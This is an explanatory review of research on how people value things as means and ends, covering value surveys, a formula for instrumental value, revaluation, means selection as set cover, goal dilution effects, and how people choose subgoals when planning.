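# Evidence on How People Represent and Revise Their Values as Means and Ends

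## What it means to value one thing for the sake of another

People value many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. For example, a woman might book a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu, and she would cancel the appointment if flu died out. Philosophers call this kind of value instrumental and contrast it with intrinsic value, the value a thing has for a person apart from anything it brings about. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study the same relation, often by changing something a person wants or believes and measuring what happens to the things that depended on it.

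An *end* is something a person values for itself. A *means* is something a person values because they believe it helps to bring about an end. The *causal link* between them is the person's belief that one thing makes another more or less likely. This belief may be false. Someone who takes a worthless supplement for her health still values it as a means. Psychologists use the term *perceived instrumentality* for how strongly a person believes that a means helps or hinders an end.

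These links can form chains. In a well-known eighteenth-century example from David Hume, a man exercises to keep his health. He wants health because sickness is painful, and he can give no further reason for hating pain. Avoiding pain is his end, health is a means to it, and exercise is a means to health. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) repeats this example and argues that such chains would let an AI system predict values a person has never shown in behaviour. A person's goals and the links among them form a *means-ends hierarchy*, in which people value the lower goals for the sake of the higher ones. The hierarchy need not be a tree, because one means can serve several ends. A vaccination may protect both the woman who gets it and a grandmother, and hand-washing may protect them both too.

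### Three levels of goals

Psychologists commonly sort goals into three levels of abstraction. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) illustrates the levels with health goals. Concrete (subordinate) goals specify exactly what to do, such as 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon or a yoga class on Thursday at four. Intermediate goals set a general course within one area of behaviour, such as getting into good physical shape or eating a healthy diet. Abstract (superordinate) goals, such as "be healthy", describe how a person would like themselves, their relationships or their society to be. In the flu case, the Thursday appointment is concrete, getting through the winter without flu is intermediate, and staying healthy is abstract.

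Abstractness and vagueness are different properties of a goal. "Exercise more on the weekend," for example, is concrete but vague. Unlike concrete goals, abstract goals have no natural finishing point, since nobody finishes being healthy on a given date.

Höchli and colleagues place abstract goals very close to values and hold that goals matter more to a person the higher they stand in the hierarchy. It does not follow that the top level contains the ends and the lower levels contain the means. The last answer in Hume's chain is pain, which is about as concrete as anything in it, and an abstract goal can be a means, as when someone wants to be healthy in order to keep working. Abstraction is a rough guide to where a goal stands in the hierarchy, but one still has to find out why the person wants it.

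### Importance is a different order

Psychologists also use "value hierarchy" to mean a ranking of values by importance. In 1973 the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in two lists of 18. The terminal values were end-states such as freedom, wisdom and a world at peace. The instrumental values were ways of behaving, such as honesty, ambition and self-control. Respondents ranked the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Although the survey used the vocabulary of means and ends, respondents were not asked to match instrumental values to the terminal values they served, so it produced two rankings with no links between them.

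The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz later had people rate values instead of ranking them. In the study reported in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), 25,863 people in 44 countries rated 56 values on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz grouped the values into ten types, among them benevolence, power and security, and arranged the types in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi averaged such ratings across nations. Benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), with power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the order of the types correlated at .80 or more with this average order. *Understanding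 values* (Schwartz, 2022) still lists being "ordered by importance relative to one another" among the six features that all values share.

None of this shows whether a person values one thing for the sake of another. Three people might all rate both health and wealth at 6, though one wants money to pay for medical care, another wants health in order to earn, and the third wants each for its own sake. Only the first would have a reason to care less about money if they learned that it would not buy better care. The circle doesn't show these differences either, because it is based on correlations among ratings. Two values are neighbours when people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly, whether or not anyone believes that one brings about the other.

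Schwartz looked for Rokeach's distinction in his data, found no trace of it in the way the values clustered, and questioned whether it was worth keeping in empirical work. He noted that people can treat any terminal value as instrumental to another, and that someone who rates "helpful" highly may well regard helpfulness as an end. He also cited a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased as both nouns and adjectives, and gave them virtually the same importance in either form. This is good evidence against sorting values into means and ends by their wording. It doesn't settle whether individuals hold some values as means and others as ends, because honesty may be a means for one person and an end for another, and the survey had no question that would distinguish the two.

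### The value of a means in numbers

A formula that de Font-Reaulx proposes turns the relation into arithmetic. Let *o* be an outcome, such as being vaccinated, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the other outcomes on which the person believes it has an effect. Write *r(o)* for the intrinsic value of *o*. Its total value is then:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Impact is the expected value, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens, minus the expected value if *o* does not happen:

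Impact(o, x) = (V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)) − (V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o))

P stands for the person's own probabilities, so the formula describes what she values given her beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0. She believes her risk of flu this winter is 15% without the vaccine and 5% with it, and vaccination has no intrinsic value for her. The expected value is 0.05 × −100 = −5 with the vaccine and 0.15 × −100 = −15 without it, so vaccination is worth the difference, +10, to her.

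Because the probabilities of flu and no flu add up to 1, the expression for Impact shrinks to a product:

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o))

The value of a means depends on how much the end matters and how much difference the means makes to achieving that end.

| What she thinks | Worth of flu | Risk without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Value of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
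| Starting case | −100 | 15% | 5% | +10 |
| Flu is milder than she thought | −20 | 15% | 5% | +2 |
| The vaccine is useless | −100 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| The vaccine is weak | −100 | 15% | 13% | +2 |

A person may become less keen on flu vaccination because flu comes to seem mild or because the vaccine comes to seem weak. The first is a change in an end, while the second is a change in a causal link and leaves her dread of flu intact. Researchers call the resulting change in the value of the earlier step, here vaccination, *revaluation*. In this example both changes lower that value to +2, so an observer who sees only that she has become less keen cannot tell whether her view of flu or of the vaccine has changed. An experimenter has to change one factor while holding the other constant, or measure both.

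The term *r(o)* matters when the means has a drawback or an appeal of its own. If she values a sore arm at −3, vaccination is worth +7 in the starting case but −1 once flu seems mild, so in the second case she stays at home. The units are arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that one can stretch or shift a utility scale without changing the preferences it expresses. A value of +10 is therefore meaningful only relative to other values on the same scale, such as the −3 for the arm.

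So far the example has treated flu as an end, but flu may be bad partly because of what it leads to. Suppose the misery of flu accounts for −60 and the other −40 comes from an exam. Missing the exam would be worth −50, and flu would raise the chance of missing it from zero to 80%. If the university cancels the exam, flu is worth only −60 and the value of vaccination falls from +10 to +6, although she has learned nothing new about flu or vaccines. In such chains, the absence of each outcome must stay at 0. Someone who applied the formula both to flu and to its absence would count the exam twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

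### Why the difference has to be causal

The ordinary conditional probability P(flu | vaccinated) is the risk of flu among people who get vaccinated. That risk could be low because the vaccine works, or because the people who get vaccinated also wash their hands and avoid crowds. Only the first explanation gives anyone a reason to want the vaccine.

This is a practical problem in medicine. *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality* (Hosseini-Moghaddam, He and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 2,279,805 people aged 66 or over in Ontario. Those who had a flu vaccination had a 22% to 24% lower risk of infection with the virus that causes COVID-19. But those who had a routine health examination also had a 15% lower risk, and there is no biological reason why a check-up should prevent an infection. The paper points to "healthy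 vaccinee bias", the tendency of health-conscious people to seek out vaccines.

Suppose infection has a value of −100 and the general risk is 10%. A 15% reduction brings the risk to 8.5%, so with plain conditional probabilities the formula gives the check-up a value of +1.5, even though the check-up does not protect against infection. To exclude such cases, de Font-Reaulx replaces *o* with *do(o)*, a notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for setting something by intervention. This means imagining that someone makes the check-up happen without changing its usual causes, such as a cautious temperament. The risk is then 10% with or without the check-up, so the value is 0. De Font-Reaulx adds that, strictly, the conditional probability should be replaced by the probability that *x* *would* occur if *o* *were* to occur.

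People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least when told what causes what. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, summarise an earlier study by Hagmayer and Sloman that told participants A was correlated with a desired outcome. Participants wanted to act on A when they read that it caused the outcome, but were comparatively indifferent when they read that a hidden factor caused both.

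Nichols and Danks tested whether people could learn causes from examples. They had 48 students watch a series of flowers bloom or fail to bloom and then choose a fertiliser, with a dollar for success. Flowers bloomed 75% of the time with one fertiliser and never without it, while the other made no difference. Of the 48 students, 45 chose the fertiliser that worked. This shows that people use links they have learned when making choices, but not whether they relied on cause or correlation, because the useless fertiliser was also uncorrelated with blooming.

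Their next experiment is closer to a means-ends chain. Sixteen of the students read that fertiliser had a 3 in 4 chance of adding nitrogen to the soil, and that nitrogen had a 4 in 5 chance of making a rose bloom, so fertiliser worked 60% of the time. A bloom paid $3 if they chose fertiliser and $1 if they chose to add nitrogen directly. Fertiliser was the better bet, worth $1.80 on average against $0.80, and eleven of the sixteen chose it. When asked to rate out of 100 how strongly fertiliser caused blooming, six gave answers near 60, but seven gave answers near 75, the strength of the first step alone. The group is tiny, but the results suggest that people can follow a chain well enough to choose sensibly and still misjudge how much the final outcome depends on the first step.

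### Reward, value and two ways of finding a value

Reinforcement learning studies how a learner can come to act in ways that gain the most reward. A *reward function* assigns each state or outcome its immediate worth, while a *value function* gives a state's total worth, including the later rewards it is expected to lead to. Being vaccinated has little or no immediate reward, or a slightly negative one if the arm is sore, so any further value it has comes from the later rewards expected to follow.

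In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected value of a state, whereas the formula above gives the difference a means makes to that value. The state of being vaccinated is worth −5, since a 5% risk of a −100 outcome remains. The formula subtracts the −15 that she faces without the vaccine, so vaccination is worth +10 as a means. For a man whose natural resistance holds his risk at 5% with or without the vaccine, the state is still worth −5, but vaccination is worth 0 as a means because it makes no difference. De Font-Reaulx regards this subtraction as the formula's main departure from the standard equation.

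*Model-based* evaluation computes a thing's value from a model of what leads to what. *Model-free* evaluation uses a value stored from past experience, with no record of why the thing was good. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, put the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, with compromises between them such as the successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow. They also note that the distinction parallels an older one in psychology, between goal-directed and habitual behaviour.

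The two kinds of evaluation give different results when something changes. Suppose the woman reads that this year's vaccine does not match this year's flu. If she evaluates vaccination from a model, she replaces 5% with 15% and the value immediately drops from +10 to 0. If she relies on a stored value, it is still +10, because it changes only when she experiences the results of vaccination. With a learning rate of one fifth, and counting each wasted vaccination as a result of 0, the stored value would fall to 8 after one winter and 6.4 after the next.

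Experimenters use this contrast as a test. In reward devaluation, they make an outcome stop being rewarding, for instance by moving the water to a new place in a maze. If a rat with little training then stops running to the old place, Abel and Ho explain, researchers take that as evidence that a goal rather than a habit was guiding it. In their human example, the link between means and end changes instead of the reward. A runner who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching matters for this and adds it to her routine.

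### Three questions for every case

The formula describes someone who holds all the links in mind and updates at once. How closely real people match this description depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to every experiment on means and ends.

1. What structure does the person represent? She may have a whole network of goals, a single chain, or only a stored sense that vaccination is a good thing.
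2. Does a change in an end or a link reach the means? It may do so fully, partly, late or not at all, and people may respond to a changed end more readily than to a changed link.
3. Does the means acquire value of its own? In the formula, this would be a rise in *r(o)* from zero, so that she wants the vaccination even when it protects her from nothing.

The last two are easy to confuse. If she still wants the vaccination the day after learning that it is useless, it may have become an end for her, or its stored value may not have been updated yet. More experience can help separate these explanations, because a stored value should shrink with each winter that the vaccination doesn't help, while she would continue to value the vaccination if she had come to want it for itself.

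## Choosing means when several goals share them

The vaccination formula gives the value of one means at a time. But people often have to choose several means together, and when these serve some of the same goals, the value of each depends on which others the person already has. Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023) studied how well people make such choices in *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*. They drew a graph with means along the bottom, goals along the top, and a line from each means to every goal it achieves. A person achieves a goal by picking any one of the means connected to it. In their basic model, all goals have the same value and all means have the same cost.

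Suppose someone has six goals and three possible means. Means A serves goals 1, 2 and 3, means B serves goals 4, 5 and 6, and means C serves goals 2, 3, 4 and 5. A and B together serve all six goals. An obvious rule, which computer scientists call a greedy method, is to keep choosing the means that serves the most remaining goals. Someone who follows it chooses C first, which leaves goals 1 and 6. Only A serves goal 1 and only B serves goal 6, so they end up with all three means.

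The *set cover* problem is to achieve every goal with as few means as possible. The related *maximum coverage* problem is to achieve as many goals as possible with a fixed number of means. If she can use only one means, C is the best choice, with four goals. If she can use two, the greedy method picks C and then either A or B, which together achieve five goals. A and B together achieve all six, so the best pair does not include the best single means.

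C therefore serves four additional goals for someone who has no other means, but none for someone who already has A and B. C can become more useful to the second person if she gives up goals it doesn't serve. If she stops caring about goals 1 and 6, C alone covers the remaining four and can replace both A and B, even though she values those four goals exactly as she did before.

### Why the problem is hard, and when it is easier

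With three means, she can check every combination, but with 24 there are 2²⁴ possible sets, or nearly 17 million. Both problems are *NP-hard*, which means a fast algorithm for either one would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for either problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

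NP-hardness describes a problem in general, and many individual cases are still easy. Reichman and colleagues therefore measured how hard a particular network of goals and means is by how close it is to a tree, which is a connected graph without loops. A person can deal with each goal more or less separately in a tree-like network, but each choice affects many others in a network with many loops.

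The exact measure is *treewidth*. Finding it involves sorting the graph's points into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. The two ends of every line must share at least one bag, and the bags containing any given point must be connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the number of points in its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. A graph that is itself a tree has a treewidth of 1. The example above has two loops, one through A, 2, C and 3 and the other through B, 4, C and 5. No bag has to hold more than three points, such as A, C and 2, so the treewidth is 2. If C served only goals 3 and 4, both loops would disappear, and the greedy method would correctly pick A and B.

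One known algorithm solves both problems in time proportional to 2ʷ × n, where w is the treewidth and n the number of points. Raising the treewidth from 5 to 14 multiplies that time by 512. Reichman and colleagues suggested that the simple rules people use, such as greedy ones, may go wrong less often when the network resembles a tree. They did not suggest that people run the algorithm in their heads.

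### Three experiments

The team built 20 networks, each with 24 activities, 24 goals and 96 lines. They started from fairly tree-like networks and randomly rewired some of the lines, which gave treewidths from 5 to 14 without changing the networks' size. Every activity served exactly four goals, so a rule of starting with the most useful activity didn't help with the first choice.

Each online participant solved one network for a fictional person who was short of time. The activities included working out at the gym and volunteering to improve the company's website, and the goals included getting fit and earning more money. The researchers recorded how many participants found a best possible solution, and they scored each solution as a ratio to the best one. In the six-goal example, using three means where two suffice would score 2/3.

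| Experiment | Task | People recruited | Treewidth and share finding the best solution | Treewidth and solution quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 24 goals with the fewest activities | 655 | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| 2 | As many goals as possible with five activities | 545 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| 3 | As in 1, with New Year's resolutions as goals and no drawing | 600 | −0.76 | −0.60 |

The last two columns give correlations across the 20 networks. All are statistically significant except the correlation of −0.44, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. In the first experiment, more than 90% of participants found a best solution on the network with treewidth 5, compared with about 30% on the one with treewidth 14.

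Lack of effort does not seem to explain the failures. Participants in the first two experiments rated their motivation to find the best solution at about 8 out of 9, and those with harder networks reported no less motivation. They also did not reliably rate the harder networks as more difficult. The third experiment tested whether people failed because they had trouble following a tangled drawing. It replaced the lines with a list of the goals each activity would achieve, and the correlation was stronger than before.

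It is less clear whether treewidth itself explains the differences in success. All three experiments used the same 20 networks, and several other properties of these networks also predicted success. In the second experiment, the number of ways to reach a best solution by adding one activity at a time correlated with success at 0.73, well above the figure for treewidth. The results are therefore good evidence that the pattern of shared means affects how well people choose, but weaker evidence about which feature of the pattern is responsible.

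Giving the goals equal values also made the task easier than most real choices. In a follow-up, Reichman and colleagues gave the goals different values and asked people to pick the five means with the highest total value. Only 7% of answers were optimal, and with so few successes they could no longer detect an effect of treewidth.

Participants in the main experiments could also see every goal and link. The experiments therefore show how people choose from a network they are given, but not whether people carry such networks in their heads. In everyday life, a person may overlook some of her goals. Höchli and colleagues cite evidence that the more committed people are to a goal, the more thinking about it keeps their other goals out of mind. Someone focused on one goal in this way would choose means for it without noticing which ones also serve her other goals.

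### Goal systems theory

Reichman and colleagues took the idea of a network from *goal systems theory*, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out in 2002. In this theory goals and means form an associative network, much like concepts in memory. Thinking of a goal brings its means to mind, and some links are stronger than others. The theory distinguishes three arrangements:

- *Equifinality*: several means serve one goal. Goal 2 in the example is equifinal, because either A or C will achieve it.
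- *Multifinality*: one means serves several goals, as when a mouthwash both prevents cavities and whitens teeth.
- *Counterfinality*: a means serves one goal and harms another. Chocolate is enjoyable but bad for a diet.

The covering problem includes the first two but leaves out links in which a means harms a goal. A person who cares about that harm must also consider how much each means would harm her other goals.

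People who have several goals in mind seem to look for means that serve all of them. Köpetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, found that reminding people of other goals narrowed the lunch options they would accept to those that also served these goals. Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011), in *The multifinality constraints effect*, later reported five experiments on this narrowing. Narrowing the options this way is a sensible way to avoid conflict between goals when a suitable means exists. In the six-goal example, no means serves all the goals, and C, which comes closest, is the one to leave out.

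Köpetz also pointed out that this makes preferences among means shift with whatever other goals are active. A woman might choose a burger on Monday and a salad on Tuesday because something reminded her of her health only on Tuesday, even though she values taste and health as much as she did the day before.

### The dilution effect

Adding a second goal to a means can also make people think the means serves the first goal less well. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski demonstrated this in 2007 and called it dilution. StartupNation's *The Surprising Behavioral Science That Built Five Guys*, a popular business article, describes one of their experiments. Some people read that eating tomatoes helps to prevent cancer, and others read that it helps to prevent both cancer and a degenerative eye disease. Both groups then rated how effective tomatoes were. The article presents the experiment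 as key evidence that people think something is less effective when it is said to achieve more.

Zhang and colleagues explained dilution by proposing that a means has a roughly constant total of associative strength to share among its goals, so each new link weakens the others. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes another of the 2007 experiments, which had the opposite result. All participants listed things they could accomplish in a library, and one group also listed two goals they could *not* accomplish there. That group rated going to the library as more instrumental.

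Adding means to a goal appears to have a similar effect to adding goals to a means. Schumpe and colleagues cite 2015 work on alternative means by Bélanger and colleagues as evidence that a means seems less instrumental when other means serve the same goal. *Diluting Identity*, a University of Maryland dissertation, applied this idea to social groups, treating them as means to their members' goals. In its first two studies, people identified less with a group when other groups serving the same goal came easily to mind.

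A means might seem more effective when it harms another goal, since serving extra goals seems to make it less so. Schumpe and colleagues tested this in five studies. In the first, 96 people with tattoos named their main reason for getting one, such as showing off or rebelling against their parents, and rated both the pain and how well the tattoo had served that purpose. Those who reported more pain also rated tattooing as more effective, with a correlation of 0.42. This could have other explanations. Large tattoos probably hurt more and are also better for showing off, and people who have gone through pain may want to believe it was worth it.

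In the second study, an experiment, 49 students read about a mouthwash for preventing sore throats. One version of the slogan said it would kill germs without burning, and the other said it burned. Students thought the burning mouthwash was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be. Later studies found that the effect was strongest when people cared about both the goal the means served and the goal it harmed.

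A lower rating for one goal need not make a means less attractive overall. *How the environment evokes actions that lead to different goals* cites several studies in which people placed a higher total value on products and means that served more than one goal. This is a problem for a strict version of the constant-total account. Suppose a mouthwash scores 80 for preventing cavities. Under that account, adding whitening as an equally important goal would leave 40 points for each, and the total value would not change. If both findings are right, the cavity score must fall, but not as far as 40. With 65 points for each goal, for instance, the mouthwash would seem worse for cavities but have a total value of 130.

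There is little independent evidence for dilution. Kruglanski co-wrote both the 2007 paper and *Counterfinality*, and he supervised Köpetz's dissertation. Non-exhaustive searches of the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public register of replications, including its *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* listing, found no attempt to repeat the experiments by Zhang and colleagues or by Bélanger and colleagues. The well-known *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) concerns a different dilution effect, unrelated to goals and means. It tested, with 796 participants, whether irrelevant information weakens people's predictions of students' grades.

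### Error or reasonable inference?

Dilution may be a reasonable inference, because people know that specialised tools often do a job better than all-purpose ones, and a second function suggests that a tool is not specialised. Still, a mouthwash that also whitens teeth need not be any worse at preventing cavities.

Suppose half of all mouthwashes are specialised and prevent 80% of cavities, while the other half are all-purpose and prevent 60%. Suppose also that 90% of the specialised ones advertise one benefit, but only 30% of the all-purpose ones do, and that the rest of both kinds advertise two. Then three quarters of the one-benefit mouthwashes are specialised, and a buyer should expect a one-benefit mouthwash to prevent 75% of cavities. Only one in eight of the two-benefit mouthwashes is specialised, so the buyer should expect a two-benefit mouthwash to prevent 62.5% and would be correct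 to rate it lower for cavities.

*One Function One Tool?* reviews evidence that learners tend to make a similar assumption about tools, assigning one function to each object. This can help children quickly make sense of the many unfamiliar artefacts around them, but it can also stop people from seeing new uses for familiar ones.

The inference makes less sense for tomatoes. Nobody designed them by dividing limited ingredients between cancer and eye disease, and listing more benefits doesn't change what is in them. A reader might still suppose that a leaflet lists only one benefit because that benefit is exceptional. That explanation fails for the library experiment, because the participants wrote the lists themselves and learned nothing new about libraries.

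Two further findings count against explanations based on inferences about the tool. Etkin's *From One to Many* (2013) found that a good mood made foods such as green tea and nut bars seem less useful for pursuing several goals at once. Her explanation is that people in a good mood see the goals as more different from each other. Their mood gives them no information about how specialised a nut bar is. *Highly Restrictive Goals Turn Temptations into Multifinal Means* examined goals that forbid a great deal, such as a very strict diet. Breaking the rules of such a goal can serve a second purpose, asserting one's freedom. People judged temptations less instrumental than means to the goal when the goal was highly restrictive, but not when it was less so. Yet a highly restrictive goal made them want the forbidden temptations more than the permitted ones.

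Dilution probably has more than one cause. With manufactured products, people may often be making a fair guess about design, while association better explains the library result. An experimenter could separate the two by telling everyone that tests had shown the mouthwash to prevent 80% of cavities, then mentioning the whitening to only half of them. A reasonable buyer would ignore the whitening when judging how well the mouthwash prevents cavities, so if people who heard about it still gave lower ratings for cavity prevention, they would be making an error.

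### What a model loses with one end per means

Etkin calls the picture of one means serving one goal "overly simplistic". Its most obvious flaw is a wrong prediction about revaluation. Suppose the woman for whom vaccination is worth +10 because it protects her from flu also wants to protect her grandmother. She values flu in her grandmother at −200 and believes that her own vaccination cuts her grandmother's risk from 10% to 4%. This adds +12, for a total of +22. If she then learns that flu would be harmless to her, vaccination is still worth +12, and she still has good reason to get vaccinated.

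If vaccination no longer protected a woman, a model that included only her own protection as a goal would predict that she places a value of 0 on it. If she went to the clinic anyway, a researcher using that model would have to attribute her visit to habit or to vaccination having become an end in itself. Before drawing either conclusion, the researcher has to check whether vaccination still serves another of her goals.

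Dilution complicates this, because the formula adds up the effects on different ends and assumes that the links do not influence one another. If the links compete, losing one end should make the vaccination seem better at serving the other. The woman might then believe that it protects her grandmother more than she had thought, and its value would end up above +12. Researchers could check this by asking her about her grandmother's risk before and after the change.

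An observer who makes the same assumption can misread her choices. If he sees her pick A and B in the six-goal example and credits each with a single goal, he will miss four of her six goals. If he also knows that C serves goals 2, 3, 4 and 5, he may think she rejected C because she cares little about those goals, when she rejected it because A and B already achieve them.

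## How people break a task into subgoals

Reichman and colleagues showed their participants every goal and every means at once. Often, though, a person knows only her starting point and her final goal, and has to choose the intermediate goals, or *subgoals*, herself. Someone who wants to cook dinner might first choose a recipe and then buy the ingredients. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse.

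In one of their examples, someone leaving work has a letter to post. She rarely walks straight from work to the post office, so she would have to work out a route. But she knows a café that is easy to get to, and the route from there to the post office is easier to plan. Going to the café first replaces one hard planning problem with two easy ones, though the walk may be slightly longer.

### What the planner maximises

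The model treats an environment as a graph of states, such as places, joined by possible moves. At the lowest of its three levels, a search algorithm looks for a route from a state *s* to a subgoal *z*. The value of that leg is:

R(s, z) = the expected value of (−length of the route − run time of the search)

The run time is the number of steps the algorithm takes to find the route. One more step of search counts the same as one more move.

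The middle level joins legs into a whole plan. If *g* is the final goal and *Z* is the set of available subgoals, the value of being at *s* is:

V(s) = the highest value of R(s, z) + V(z), where z is any member of Z or g itself, and V(g) = 0

This value function subtracts the effort of thinking. The planner may choose *g* directly, so she can ignore the subgoals whenever they don't help. At the top level, the model selects the set *Z* that gives the highest average value over the journeys that might come up, so a good subgoal has to be useful for many of them.

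The run time depends on the algorithm. *Breadth-first search* checks every place one move away, then every place two moves away, and so on. It stores each place it has checked. *Iterative deepening* follows one path at a time up to a limit of one move, then starts again with a limit of two, then three. It checks many places repeatedly but stores only its current path. A *random walk* moves to a random neighbouring place until it reaches the target.

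### A bottleneck worked through

Suppose streets A and B lead from the office to the café, streets C and D lead from the café to the post office, and there are no other connections. The café is a *bottleneck*, a state that every route between the two sides passes through. Each street also counts as a place, so the shortest route takes four moves. Each visit to a place during the search, including the start, counts as one unit.

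Iterative deepening with a limit of one move covers the office, A and B, which uses 3 units. A limit of two uses 5 units and a limit of three uses 11, still without reaching the post office. The search with a limit of four finds it after 5.3 units on average, for a total of 24.3. With the café as a subgoal, the first leg uses 6 units and the second uses 9.3, including some unnecessary search of the streets leading back to the office, for a total of 15.3. The walk still takes four moves, so the value of the plan rises from −28.3 to −19.3.

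| Subgoal | Search cost, office to post office | Search cost, post office to office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Café | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Street A or B | 18.7 | 15.5 | 17.1 |
| Street C or D | 15.5 | 18.7 | 17.1 |

The café is the best single subgoal in both directions. But with breadth-first search on this tiny map, using the café as a subgoal increases the work from 7 units to 10.5, because the second leg checks the first half of the map again. On a larger grid, Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal halfway along the path reduced the work for both of these searches. The café doesn't help a random walk, which has to pass through it anyway. Whether a place makes a good subgoal therefore depends on how the person plans as well as on the map.

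### Rival accounts on 11,117 graphs

Two earlier accounts explain subgoals without considering how much computation planning takes. Solway and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people divide an environment into regions so that they can describe the best routes as briefly as possible, reusing pieces of one route in another. Tomov and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people infer the structure of the environment, grouping states that have many connections with each other and few with the rest. In both accounts, subgoals lie at the borders between regions.

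Earlier studies mostly used graphs with an obvious bottleneck, where all these accounts make much the same prediction. Correa and colleagues calculated the predictions for all 11,117 different ways of connecting eight states into a single graph. With iterative deepening, the planning-cost model's predictions were close to those of *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. With a random walk, they were close to those from counting each state's neighbours. Researchers had already proposed both measures as rules of thumb for finding subgoals, and the analysis gives a reason why they might work. The two rival accounts' predictions differed from these and from each other, so an experiment could distinguish between the accounts.

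### The navigation experiment

The researchers drew 30 graphs at random from the 1,676 that suited their experiment. Of the 952 people who completed it online, they analyzed the 806 who had navigated efficiently enough, which left 21 to 30 people per graph. The states were icons arranged at random around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. Each participant first made 60 journeys. They could see only the connections from their current icon, but they were shown the full map after every four journeys. Half the journeys were short filler trips, chosen so that the most visited states would not automatically be the best subgoals.

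The researchers then asked participants three questions to identify their subgoals. For ten journeys, participants planned a route and chose a location they would visit along the way. For the same ten journeys, they said which location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none. Finally, they said which location they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again. Across states, answers to the first two questions had a correlation of 0.98, and each had a correlation of 0.58 with the teleportation answers.

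The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Account | Location along the way | Stated subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
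| Compressing behaviour | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferring structure | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited each state | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

The planning-cost account beat both rivals on every question when it assumed that people search by iterative deepening, but came last when it assumed that they search at random. Nobody has established which algorithm people use. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, for instance, found that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem, but it did not identify the algorithm. A theory with several versions has more chances to fit the data, although the researchers had preregistered the comparison between the iterative-deepening version and the compression account. A more serious worry is that both rivals predict regions, which the researchers had to convert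 into subgoals. A different conversion might have improved the rivals' scores.

The subgoals participants named were also only modestly related to their behaviour. When a journey had several equally short routes, the route participants had chosen matched the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they use subgoals without being prompted.

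Eye movements offer a way to check how people plan without asking them. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) gave 34 people in virtual reality 15 seconds to study a map before steering a boat through it. The strongest predictor of where they looked was how much the map's connectivity depended on a tile. People evidently notice bottlenecks before they move, but this doesn't show that they make them subgoals.

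### Calculated or learned?

The best predictor in the experiment was betweenness centrality, which has no term for how much computation planning takes. Correa and colleagues suggested that people use something like it as a shortcut. People need some shortcut, because a brute-force search for the best subgoals takes more computation than solving the original task. But calculating betweenness exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of states.

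Li and McClelland (2025) showed in *Learning to Decompose* that a learner could pick up the preference from practice. They trained small neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 graphs, showing them equally short paths equally often. On journeys held back from training, the networks found a correct path 80% or 98% of the time, depending on the network's design. When several paths were equally short, they more often produced ones through states with high betweenness. The effect was small but appeared in every run, and was absent from networks trained to wander at random or to visit every state once.

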